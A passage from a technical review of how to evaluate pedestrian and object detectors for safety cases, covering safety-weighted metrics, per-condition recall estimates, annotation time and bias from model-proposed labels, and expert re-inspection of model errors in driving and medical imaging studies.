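A and B have the same recall and precision, but B misses half the people whom the car is about to hit. B therefore scores worse than A whether a nearby person counts twice or ten times as much as a distant one. C scores better than A with a factor of two and worse with a factor of ten. The ranking of A and C changes at a factor of 2.5, and the team can't use test results to decide whether the factor should be above or below that.

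Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, base their metric on the position of the predicted box. A box loses points if it fails to cover the whole object as seen from the car, or if it places the object too far away, since the car might then brake too late. A box that is too large or too close loses much less. They average this metric with a standard detection score to get NDS-USC.

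In an earlier simulation study, the team compared several metrics with the simulated car's crash rate. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, was 0.699 for mean average precision, 0.806 for the standard detection score and 0.925 for NDS-USC. The new measure without the standard score had a correlation of 0.814, so most of the improvement came from combining the two.

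Liao and colleagues also trained a model that plans the car's path, using a related measure that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest to the car. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The standard detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a team choosing between the two versions by that score would have picked the one with more collisions.

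These metrics could save reviewers some time, because a program can pick out the badly placed boxes that matter most, but people still need to use judgement. Someone has to set the strength of the weighting, for example. Liao and colleagues tried two values, and in one of their experiments each was better on some measures. Both metrics measure how well a box fits, so a person on the pavement counts as much as one in the lane at the same distance. A strong correlation also helps people only to rank detectors, not to decide what score is good enough.

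Other metrics take more factors into account. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) considers speed, among other factors, and penalises missed objects heavily in fast traffic. In tests, the 2018 detector YOLOv3 had precision values of 0.82 and 0.86 but safety scores of only 0.14 and 0.20, partly because precision ignores missed objects. *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane detection in one safety score, but warns that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

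### Separate estimates for each situation

Even a well-weighted score can hide a weakness in rare conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn, and estimate the model's performance in each. If $r$ is the number of people found in a situation and $s$ the number missed, the estimated recall is

$$E=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half when there is little data. The test set had only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it, so the formula gives 0.33 for this situation instead of 0. The method also reports how uncertain each estimate is. If the program cannot assign an image to one situation with certainty, it divides the result among several. For example, it might add 0.8 of a miss to rain and 0.2 to dry weather.

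Herd and colleagues tested a recent detector, YOLOv12, on 10,000 images of American roads. Overall, it found 65% of the labelled people. It did equally well on clear days, but its estimated recall was 58% on rainy nights and only 25% in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog estimate is based on just 22 people, of whom the detector found five, so the true value could plausibly be from about 10% to 44%. The poor result in fog barely affects the overall figure, because those 22 people are among 24,650.

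Once someone has labelled the images and recorded the conditions, a program can keep these estimates up to date and flag where the results are poor or there is too little data, so people do not have to search for these cases themselves. Engineers still have to decide whether to exclude fog at dawn from the ODD or collect more images, and CUBICS does not specify what recall to require.

The recorded conditions must also be correct. If a program wrongly assigned 1% of the people from clear days to fog at dawn or dusk, about 42 easy cases would join the 22 hard ones, and the estimated recall would double from 0.25 to 0.50. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into this situation, and even small amounts visibly raised the estimate. For rare situations, it may therefore be worth having a person check every image's weather label.

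The number of labels needed grows with the number of situations. To estimate a recall of about 0.25 to within five percentage points, a team needs roughly 290 labelled people in each situation, or about 500,000 labels for the 1,728 combinations of conditions in the stop-sign example. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations to reduce this number, but somebody would have to decide which ones are similar enough to group. The method also treats missing a person right in front of the car the same as missing one who is far away and mostly hidden. Herd and colleagues consider weighting misses by severity or dividing the situations more finely, but warn that this would require still more data.

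## Interviews and timings on labelling and checking data

Half a million labels could take one person several months or several years, depending on how long each label takes and how often someone has to redo it. Practitioners have discussed relabelling in interviews, and a few projects recorded how long their annotators worked, which helps estimate the time per label.

### What practitioners say goes wrong

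*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with people across the car industry about how labelling errors arise. Between October 2024 and April 2025, the team held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes, producing about 50 hours of transcripts. The companies included a car maker, its suppliers and a firm that labels data for others. Two researchers independently sorted about 1,050 passages by topic. The team then dropped every topic that came up three times or fewer, which reduced 64 topics to 18 types of error.

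| Group | Types of error | Causes the experts named | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes, no feedback loop, privacy omissions, missing edge cases, selection bias, unsynchronised sensors | Unclear requirements, rare quality reviews, no way to flag unusual cases | Models that struggle in rain or at night, mistakes that recur in every round |
| Accuracy | Wrong class, badly placed boxes, wrong level of detail, insufficient guidance, bias | Tired annotators, overlapping classes, too much trust in automatic labels | Noisy training data, trouble avoiding objects whose size the label understates |
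| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators, ambiguous instructions, unknown purpose, poor hand-offs, too little review, no common standards, labels that differ between sensors | Contradictory guidelines, requirements that change on their way to the annotators, the cost of a second check | Rework before training can start |

Many of these causes lie outside the labelling. An expert at the labelling firm said that annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages of guidelines. Others found their guidelines too vague, for example about which pedestrians are "relevant" or what to do with a person on a scooter. One project used a list of classes from the United States that didn't include trams. Annotators told a machine learning expert that they could do better work if they knew what the data was for.

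Two interviewees also raised concerns about checking. A university researcher said that with so much data "manual review is not economically viable", so errors go unnoticed. A research engineer with one year's experience described labelling companies that aimed for 95% accuracy and did all their checking by hand. Given their backgrounds, both were probably describing other people's work.

In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) looked at an earlier step, deciding what data to collect. They interviewed ten people, eight from five companies and two from universities, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and identified 17 challenges from their answers. Six said they lacked requirements for the variety of the data or criteria for when it was complete. One had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather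 conditions" and asked what that meant.

The same people found it hard to specify runtime monitors, programs that watch the model while the car is driving. Five could not say which metrics or limits a monitor should use. One had no access to the inside of the model because the supplier kept it secret. A monitor can also reject correct detections, as SMIRK's out-of-distribution detector did with the construction worker. Five interviewees also said that their safety standards gave little guidance on ML, but they spoke before ISO/PAS 8800 came out in 2024.

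The ten interviews come from a master's thesis by Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022), *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, so the thesis and the article count as one piece of evidence. The thesis lists "difficulty in handling the amount of data" as a separate challenge. This is the challenge closest to a complaint about workload, but it is not a separate item in the article's list of 17.

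### How long a label takes

Published times for one bounding box run from 4 to 44 seconds, mostly because the projects counted different things.

*Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) gives the lowest figure, with 4 seconds on average to draw a box and 1 more to move to the next image. *Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance Segmentation* (2026) uses an older measurement of 7 seconds for a box and 54 for an exact outline of the object.

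The most detailed measurements are in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), for which paid annotators in India relabelled four public image collections. The researchers split the work into small tasks. An annotator first looked through an image for one class of object, such as pedestrians, and put a point on each one. This took 1.3 to 3.5 seconds per image and class, depending on the collection. Drawing or correcting a box around a point took 6.3 to 11.6 seconds, and answering a question about the object's class took about 2 seconds.

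*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier project took 44 seconds for each pedestrian box in KITTI, a collection of street images. That figure probably includes searching the images for pedestrians. Three annotators each went through 7,481 images and together produced 2,833 boxes, so the total time was less than six seconds per image viewed. The ten seconds per box assumed earlier for SMIRK's images is therefore realistic for drawing, but it leaves no time for finding the people.

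### From seconds to person-hours

Suppose a team needs a test set of 10,000 street images with pedestrian labels. KITTI has almost exactly one pedestrian per image after the relabelling, so the team can expect about 10,000 boxes. The table uses the times that Penquitt and colleagues measured on KITTI, first with one person doing each task once and then with as many repeats as they used.

| Task | Done once | Repeated as in the project |
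|---|---|---|
| Search 10,000 images | 10 hours | 29 hours (three people) |
| Draw or correct 10,000 boxes | 20 hours | 41 hours (two people) |
| Confirm that each box holds a pedestrian | None | 94 hours (11 or more answers) |
| Total | 30 hours | 164 hours |

The repeats make the job more than five times as long, mostly because of the class answers. About half of the KITTI boxes got more than 11 answers, often because annotators disagreed or could not tell what they were looking at.

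The extra work improved the labels. Experts who checked samples of the images found that the original labels lacked 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, and 41.5% in KITTI. After relabelling with three searchers per image, the labels still lacked 3.8% and 11.6%. The KITTI figures include regions that its makers had left unlabelled on purpose.

### Why stated and measured effort differ

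Penquitt and colleagues paid for 5,000 hours of work on all four collections, but multiplying the published task times by the numbers of images, boxes and answers gives roughly 4,000. Some of the difference probably went on extra answers that they collected as a check. The paid hours average 79 seconds for each of the roughly 227,000 boxes, about ten times as long as it takes to draw one. At that rate, the half-million labels for the stop-sign conditions would take 11,000 hours, compared with about 1,000 for drawing alone.

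Even the figure of 5,000 hours excludes much of the work. The researchers wrote a labelling policy for each collection, experts removed duplicate boxes, and somebody decided one by one whether to keep 5,435 original boxes that the new annotators had not drawn. If reading guidelines takes two minutes a page, each annotator needs nearly five hours to read a 140-page document. A team of 40 needs 187 hours, which is more than the table gives for the whole test set.

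An interviewee who calls labelling expensive may be thinking of all this, as well as the waiting and the arguments with suppliers, while a timer records only how long an image is on the screen. People also remember a dispute over scooters better than the many boxes that caused no trouble. Interview estimates and timings can therefore differ by a factor of ten even when both are reported honestly.

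Neither group of interviewers asked how many hours the work took, and how often a topic comes up is a poor substitute. Saeeda and colleagues found that fatigue and poor automatic labels came up less often than the 18 main errors, but this does not mean they take less time. The researchers also chose interviewees for their expertise instead of sampling at random. Interviews like these can establish that a problem exists and how it arises, which timings cannot do, but they cannot show how common the problem is or how much work solving it would save.

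### Labels that a model proposes

Many teams now let a model label the data first and have people accept or correct the result. Recent timed comparisons mostly show time savings of between a quarter and a half.

| Task | By hand | With proposals | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a short video | 190 seconds | 146 seconds | 23% |
| Reviewing an hour of activity video | 60 minutes | 43 minutes | 28% |
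| Marking opinions in a text | 34.8 seconds | 24.2 seconds | 30% |
| Labelling 400 railway images | About 10 hours | 4 to 5 hours | 50–60% |

The first row comes from 180 sessions in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), and the true saving could plausibly be from 12% to 33%. The second is from *GAZE* (2025). The third, from *AnnoABSA* (2026), is based on eight people. The railway figures in *A YOLO-Based Semi-Automated Labeling Approach to Improve Fault Detection Efficiency* (2025) are rough totals from a single comparison, and people hand-labelled 100 of the 400 images in the assisted set.

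Time savings can be larger in video, where one correction can apply to many frames. *Rapid Object Annotation* (2024) reports about five times as many good boxes per second as with an older method of clicking on an object's edges.

None of the four comparisons in the table timed the drawing of bounding boxes around pedestrians. If the savings of 23% to 30% carried over to this task, labelling the test set once would take 21 to 23 hours instead of 30. A team could save more time by checking only the boxes the model proposed, but then nobody would find the pedestrians it had missed.

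### When the labels and the detector miss the same person

Suppose the model that proposes boxes misses a man in dark clothes at night. The annotator sees an image with neat boxes around everyone else and accepts it. The detector under test also misses him. Because the man appears in neither the labels nor the detector's output, the scoring program records no error. If the detector had found him, the program would have counted a false positive.

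The size of the effect depends on how much the two sets of misses overlap. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 pedestrians remain unlabelled after people have checked the proposals.

| | Labelled | Unlabelled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the detector | 920 | 10 | 930 |
| Missed by the detector | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Recall | 95.8% | 25% | 93.0% |

The test counts only the people in the first column, so the detector would pass a 95% recall requirement that it fails when everyone is counted. If the detector were no more likely to miss the unlabelled people than the others, it would miss about three of the 40, and the measured recall would be correct. Missing labels therefore distort recall only when the unlabelled people are also harder for the detector to find, which is likely if both models learned from similar data.

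An experiment on KITTI comes close to testing this, although people drew the dataset's original labels. Penquitt and colleagues trained RT-DETR, a detector from 2023, on those labels. Its average precision (averaged over several IoU thresholds and all classes) was 78.5% against the original labels and 27.3% against the new ones. Grounding DINO, another 2023 model, finds objects from text descriptions and had no extra training on KITTI. Its score rose from 29.2% on the original labels to 39.4% on the new ones, which put it ahead of RT-DETR. RT-DETR had probably learned to leave out the same objects as KITTI's annotators.

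The example exaggerates the danger to a car. About 70% of the missing objects were in regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately excluded, and many were tiny. But 961 were at least 40 pixels tall and clear enough for most annotators to agree on the class.

Models can also help to find missing labels, with similar limits. Penquitt and colleagues compared Grounding DINO's boxes with the original KITTI labels. Reviewing every box without a matching label would find practically all the label errors, but only 1.8% of the boxes would point to one. At two seconds per box, each error would take nearly two minutes to find. Reviewing only the boxes above a well-chosen confidence score would cut that to less than four seconds, because 57% of them would point to a real error, but it would miss 38% of the errors. In the 2025 project, which used older detectors, Penquitt and colleagues found that even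 the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors in pedestrian labels.

The model often responds to the missing object but gives it a low score. Lowering the cut-off for proposals would shrink the blind spot, but people would have to reject many more wrong boxes.

### How well people correct proposals

People who check a model's output may miss many of its errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors in these figures. Participants caught 82% of the misspelled numbers but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for the task.

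Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer values than the others, overlooked more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the extra step may still be harmful when checking a safety test set, because an overlooked error can hide a failure of the detector. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

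Every error in this task was a number on the screen that participants had been told to check. Finding missing boxes is harder because an unlabelled pedestrian has no label to check.

An AI's suggestions can also sway experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI's estimate and could then change their own. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a mistake of their own in only 29. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) cites experiments in which annotators were lenient about the position of boxes, accepting some with an IoU below the usual threshold of 0.5.

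The bias varies between datasets. Penquitt and colleagues asked annotators to name the class of an object with and without a suggested answer. For kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the share of answers that agreed with it by 17 percentage points. For KITTI's street scenes there was no such increase, perhaps because a car or a pedestrian is easier to recognise than a particular kind of bowl. Answering without a suggestion took about twice as long. The KITTI result is reassuring about the class assigned to a pedestrian's box, but it does not cover pedestrians who have no box.

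A biased reference can also make assistance look better than it is. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a model. Their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help when their answers were scored against labels from the collection on which it had been trained. Three radiology readers who had not seen those labels then graded the images again and found 23 of them too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

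Baltay and colleagues looked for a blind spot shared by the model and the original labels but found none. Most of the apparent benefit came from the ambiguous images, where the model had steered students towards the original label. The readers also often disagreed with each other, so their grades are only a second opinion.

### Relabelling a sample without the proposals

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the images without seeing any model's output. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators who all saw the same proposals can overstate quality, so it is not enough.

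Checking a sample of 600 from the test set of 10,000 images would take about four hours with three searchers and two people drawing boxes. If the existing labels lack 4% of the pedestrians, the sample should reveal about 24 missing ones, enough to estimate the true share at roughly 3% to 6%. The team can then run the detector on those 24. If it finds nearly all of them, the missing labels have had little effect on the recall figure. If it misses 18, as in the invented example, the published recall is too high and the team has to correct it or relabel the whole set.

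A random sample is less useful for rare cases. If ten of the 10,000 pedestrians wear reflective clothing, a sample of 600 images will miss all ten more often than not. The team therefore also needs images from conditions where it expects trouble.

Another option is a second check by a different person. For the driving data set *nuReasoning* (2026), one expert corrected the model's proposals and another audited the result. *nuReasoning* concedes that this cannot remove all of the model's systematic bias. It also discarded cases that remained ambiguous. Doing so in a test set for a safety case would remove some of the images on which a detector is most likely to fail.

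## Studies in which experts re-inspected a model's errors

When a team runs its detector on the finished test set, a program lists the apparent errors. People then review each one to find out whether the label was right, whether the error could hurt anyone, what caused it, and whether the same cause will occur on the road.

### Five reviewers and 676 mistakes

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined every apparent mistake that one model made on part of ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes. The model was an image classifier, which names an object in a picture instead of drawing boxes around objects. Experts had already recorded all the acceptable answers for each image, since a picture of a desk may also show a mouse and a screen. The model gave an acceptable answer for 96.3% of the images and apparently failed on 676.

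For 221 of these images, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had judged it before. All five reviewers judged each of these answers. Their screen showed the image, the model's answer and confidence, the recorded labels and the answers that earlier experts had rejected. They could also consult a labelling guide and browse other images of the same class. They used those images to decide what belonged in a class, even when they would have defined the class differently themselves.

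Whenever the five disagreed, they discussed the image and those in the minority made their case. The majority then decided, and a tie counted as "unclear". Discussion changed votes because one reviewer had sometimes noticed evidence that the other four had missed. In one case, background research showed that the model had correctly answered "taxi" for a yellow car without any obvious taxi sign. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in and found pictures of taxis there with the same car model and licence plate design.

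The panel cleared 140 of the 221 answers because the model was right or the label was wrong. It then reviewed the remaining 536 mistakes, including those that earlier experts had judged, and cleared another 158 as correct, unclear or badly labelled. At most 81 of the 158 were answers the earlier experts had not judged, so the panel changed at least 77 of their 455 verdicts, or 17%.

That left 378 real mistakes and raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%. The panel rated about 40% of them, or about 150, as major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understands the classes. For example, the model had called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The original count was almost 80% too high and did not show how many of the mistakes were major.

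Much of this work could not be reused for the next model. Vasudevan and colleagues also reviewed a more accurate classifier, which made 341 apparent errors on the corrected labels. In 198 of these, the classifier gave an answer that nobody had reviewed, and the panel judged 92 of those answers correct. A team that keeps its verdicts can reuse them when a new version repeats an old error, but here that applied to only 42% of the apparent errors.

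### Images that every model gets wrong

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested whether the images that every model gets wrong are the hardest ones. The study used 50,000 ImageNet photographs that two groups of people had relabelled independently. According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. All 66 classifiers in the main test got 1,892 of the images wrong, and the relabelling gave a clear result for 1,833 of those. Of these, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind that a search for hard images is meant to find.

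Guo explains the high share of wrong labels with a simple relation:

$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of wrong labels among the images that all the models fail on, and $\pi$ is the share in the whole collection. All the models fail on a share $f$ of all images and a share $c$ of the wrongly labelled ones. The published counts give $c = 0.207$ and $f = 0.0375$, so $\theta = \pi c / f = 0.111 \times 0.207 / 0.0375 = 0.61$. All the models failed on only 1.6% of the correctly labelled images. A model that recognises the object in a wrongly labelled image will normally be counted as failing, whereas all 66 models fail on a correctly labelled image only if it is very difficult.

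The effect is weaker but still large for a single model. The output of a ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, differed from the label on a quarter of the images, and 28% of those labels were wrong. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so wrong labels account for a larger share of the apparent errors that reviewers inspect.

A team can't simply calculate what share of a model's apparent errors will turn out to be wrong labels. Guo fitted a curve to the ImageNet results and used it to predict that share for a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. The prediction was 46% for the images that all 66 classifiers failed on, but people who relabelled the set had found 67%.

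Data that safety depends on also contains wrong labels. In a 2025 project, Penquitt and colleagues checked 1,497 street images from KITTI, which together had 896 pedestrian labels. They found 228 pedestrians without a label and 156 with a badly placed box.

Medical reports have similar gaps. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three programs that look for bleeding in head scans, using 3,902 scans that two radiologists had each reported on. The researchers re-examined the 385 scans that a radiologist or a program had marked as positive or uncertain, and confirmed bleeding in 176. Both radiologists had missed eight of these bleeds, and the best program had found six of the eight. If the hospital had used the second radiologist's reports as labels, those six would have counted as false alarms, in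 addition to the program's real false alarms, which numbered at most 39.

### AI judges of labels

Guo also tested whether two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, could check the labels. An image counted as mislabelled only if both models flagged it. On ImageNet photographs that other models tend to get wrong, 86% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the two models found 68% of all the wrong labels. On randomly chosen photographs, they found only 47%.

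The judges did much worse on ImageNet-A, a benchmark of photographs that an earlier classifier had failed on. They flagged 4.0% of a sample of 600 images. One person labelled 200 of these images without seeing any model's output and could decide on 140. Of those, 14 (10%) had wrong labels, and the judges had flagged only one of the 14.

The human figure of 10% is uncertain. Based on the 140 decided images, the true share could plausibly be from 5% to 16%, and depending on the 60 undecided images, the share for the sample could be from 7% to 37%. The annotator was also lenient. Guo had mixed in 30 images with known answers, and the annotator accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels on which they reached a decision. Correcting for this would raise the human figure to 14% and make the judges look worse.

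The judges passed Guo's accuracy test on ImageNet but later failed on ImageNet-A. A team that wants to use such judges therefore has to measure their accuracy on a human-labelled sample of its own images, and measure it again when the source of the images changes.

### Whether an error matters

If the data include positions and speeds, a program can rank some errors by danger. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* describes a KITTI scene in which a detector found five of nine objects (56% recall) and reported nothing false (100% precision). It missed a cyclist whom the car could hit, so the safety score was 0.

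Judging other errors requires someone who understands the traffic. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that missed the vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames, or about 19 seconds at the two frames a second that the published figures imply. Avoiding a collision by braking would have required 10 m/s², the top of the scale. A gentle lane change would also have avoided it, but only if the next lane was free. The method also flagged two missed objects on the opposite road, because it ignores lanes. The paper warns that none of its scores is enough to establish that an event is safety-critical.

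In medicine, reviewers can judge an error by how it would affect the patient. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service for the Simultaneous Assessment* (2025), Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues had expert radiologists sort all 423 errors that a commercial AI service made on 229 CT scans.

| Severity | Written definition | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
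| Minor | No change in treatment or follow-up | 62.9% | Missed harmless cyst under 5 mm |
| Intermediate | Further tests, but the main treatment is unlikely to change | 31.7% | False alarm about an enlarged lymph node |
| Major | Likely to change the treatment or main diagnosis | 5.4% | Missed mass in the liver |

The service produced 262 false alarms and 161 misses. Roughly 23 of these errors were major, and 20 of those were misses. About one miss in eight was therefore major, compared with roughly one false alarm in 90.

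The severity of an error also depends on whether somebody catches it later. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, two expert radiologists reviewed all 420 marks an AI had made on mammograms and found 304 of them false. The second reader had corrected 29 of 46 false marks on large benign calcifications, but only 9 of 42 on benign masses. The team needs this kind of information to decide which errors the rest of the system can handle.

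Few medical studies examine a model's errors in detail. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography AI, found seven suitable studies with 447,676 examinations. Five reported errors as false positives or false negatives. Only one reported errors of location, and only one reported technical errors.

### What caused it, and whether it will happen again

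Two products with similar error counts can fail for different reasons. Two of the programs that Järlevi and colleagues tested raised false alarms on 105 and 94 scans. The reviewers traced 85 of the first program's 110 false marks to normal structures between the halves of the brain (a membrane and the large veins along it). Only 7 of the second program's 98 false marks had this cause. The others included 23 in brain tissue and 11 on image artefacts, and the reviewers could not explain 17. The first program's maker can start by adding more images of this one region to its training data, but the second program's maker has no such obvious place to start.

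*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) reported that the best pedestrian detectors of the time made ten times as many errors as a person at about 95% recall. In a similar inspection, the researchers looked through the detectors' failures and used programs to measure properties such as blur and contrast. They found that badly placed boxes were an important source of confident false positives, so they worked on box placement.

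Inspection sometimes finds no common cause. *Ankle fracture classification using deep learning* reports many plaster casts and faint fractures among its model's failures, but no clear pattern. Vasudevan and colleagues counted 481 confusions between pairs of ImageNet classes. Most pairs occurred once or twice, and the most frequent occurred five times, so extra training images for a few classes would have fixed few of the errors.

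Inspecting the training data can still explain individual errors. For example, the classifier labeled a picture "dishwasher" although it contained no dishwasher. Eight of the ten most similar training images showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view, so the model had probably learned to associate dishes with dishwashers.

The cause of an error matters to the safety case if it can occur within the ODD. Most of SMIRK's errors with distant children, for instance, occurred beyond the range the system had to cover. An error on a rare disease can be more serious than its count suggests. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, an AI system misread 14 of the 148 X-rays that more than 90% of the radiologists got right. One showed Paget's disease, a bone disorder the system had not learned to identify. The system is likely to fail again on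 other patients with the disease, and a test set without such patients would not reveal the problem.

Test data can also leave out a cause of errors that is common in real use. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed software that marks possible polyps on live video of the bowel. Bubbles and faeces often trigger false alarms, but most studies had tested the software on well-cleaned bowels. In one study where the cleaning varied, up to 60% of the marks were false alarms.

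### How far results from photographs carry over

The driving and medical studies support the general lesson from ImageNet that people should check the labels behind apparent errors, but the ImageNet percentages do not apply to these fields. About 78% of the real mistakes in the 2022 review were confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. A detector whose only class is pedestrians cannot make most of these mistakes, and its label errors are mainly missing or badly placed boxes.

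The figures for KITTI also depend heavily on what counts as a label error. The later project by Penquitt and colleagues applied two sets of rules to every object class. The loose rules include objects of any size if at least half the annotators' answers support the class. The strict rules require a height of at least 40 pixels and 80% support.

| Label error in KITTI | Loose rules | Strict rules |
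|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 22,710 | 961 |
| Badly placed box | 7,167 | 2,174 |
| Wrong class | 1,026 | 479 |

Missing boxes amount to 57.4% of the original labels under the loose rules and 2.4% under the strict ones. They are the most common problem under the loose rules, while badly placed boxes are the most common under the strict ones.

A classifier gives one main answer per image, while a detector can propose many low-confidence boxes. The share of unmatched boxes that point to a label error therefore depends on the confidence cut-off, as it did on KITTI, and cannot be compared with the 44% of apparent mistakes that the ImageNet panel found were not mistakes.

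The severity ratings are the least applicable to safety assurance, because the panel judged how obvious a mistake was, which has little to do with harm. Missing a liver tumour can delay treatment even if the tumour was hard to see, whereas missing a small, easily seen cyst changes nothing for the patient.

### Where reviewers go wrong

The two relabelings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. This sounds better than it is, because most labels are right and two groups would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then for the counts that Guo reports

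$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.860-0.771}{1-0.771}=0.39$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the scale that Järlevi and colleagues use, 0.39 is only "fair". Of the 9,858 labels that at least one group judged wrong, both groups judged only 3,008 wrong. They disagreed partly because one group drew a box around every noticeable object, while the other accepted or rejected answers that models had proposed.

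People who review a model's errors can expect even harder cases than people who label a whole data set. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* tested an AI detector of broken necks on about 326 patients. The first two radiologists disagreed on 25 patients (8%), and 10 of the AI's 29 errors were on those patients. A team that measures its reviewers' agreement on a random sample will probably overestimate how well they agree on the errors.

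The model's answer can influence the reviewers too. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists read eight chest X-rays that did not show the disease in question. They wrongly reported the disease in 51% of readings without AI and in 86% when the AI had wrongly called the image abnormal. Eight images is a small sample, but a similar effect may have made the ImageNet panel more lenient, since its reviewers saw the model's answer and confidence on screen.

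Whether false alarms tire doctors is harder to measure. Hsieh and colleagues cite an analysis in which false alarms outnumbered real polyps by 25 to 1, and argue that repeated alarms reduce doctors' attention. They also cite a study in which doctors reported no extra fatigue, but question its objectivity because supporters of the software ran it.

Even an alert reviewer cannot find errors that are missing from the list under review. Nobody re-examined the 3,517 head scans that both radiologists and all three programs had called negative, so the results omit any bleed that all five missed. If someone checked 300 of these scans at random and found no bleeds, there could still be up to about 35 among the 3,517, a fifth of the number confirmed. Similarly, the ImageNet panel could not discover a wrong label if the model had given the same wrong answer.

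### The dispute over subjectivity

Critics can argue that such reviews are too subjective to count as evidence in a safety case. In colonoscopy, for example, some studies report 0.07 to 0.2 false alarms per examination from the software, while others report 26 to 27. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the gap to different definitions. Some researchers ignored brief alarms, and more than 90% of alarms lasted less than half a second. Experts also decided case by case what counted as a false alarm, which leaves room for error.

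Experts can also draw different conclusions from the same findings. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* reports that doctors dismissed over 95% of one program's false alarms without losing time and spent less than ten seconds per examination on the rest. Hsieh and colleagues discuss what appears to be the same study and doubt that the false alarms are harmless, because examinations with more of them tended to take longer.

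Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024), Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues used software to find disagreements between an AI's reading of chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports. A radiologist employed by the software's maker reviewed all 5,289 disagreements and judged 47 to be important findings that the reports had missed. Radiologists at the study's two hospitals rejected 12 of the 47. Nechaev and colleagues, some of whom work for the maker of the CT service, published no measure of how well the experts agreed on severity.

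A more serious objection is that reviewing only apparent errors can raise the score but never lower it. The ImageNet panel looked at 676 answers that the program had marked wrong and at none of the more than 17,000 that it had marked right. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark of difficult photographs. Accepting the classes people had found in each image, in addition to the original label, raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only the classes people had found and left out images without any, accuracy on the remaining images rose from 64.3% to just 65.3%, because the model also lost credit for answers that had matched a wrong label.

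Defenders of inspection can reply that the score also depends on human judgement, because people drew the boxes, decided which pedestrians to include and chose the IoU threshold. Skipping the review would only leave those decisions unchecked. Defenders can also point to several ways to make the review more reliable.

In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists on a panel of seven contradicted the AI in 86 cases. The radiologists were right in 76 of these cases and the AI in 10, so even a large majority of the panel was wrong in about one in nine.

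Written criteria help reviewers apply the same standard, and they let outsiders dispute that standard or check whether reviewers followed it. The CT study defined its three grades of severity by an error's effect on treatment. For driving, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes rules for sorting a detector's errors. Under these rules, missing a person in a distant crowd is less serious than missing one directly in front of the car, and a second box on the same pedestrian is less serious than a box on something that looks nothing like a person.

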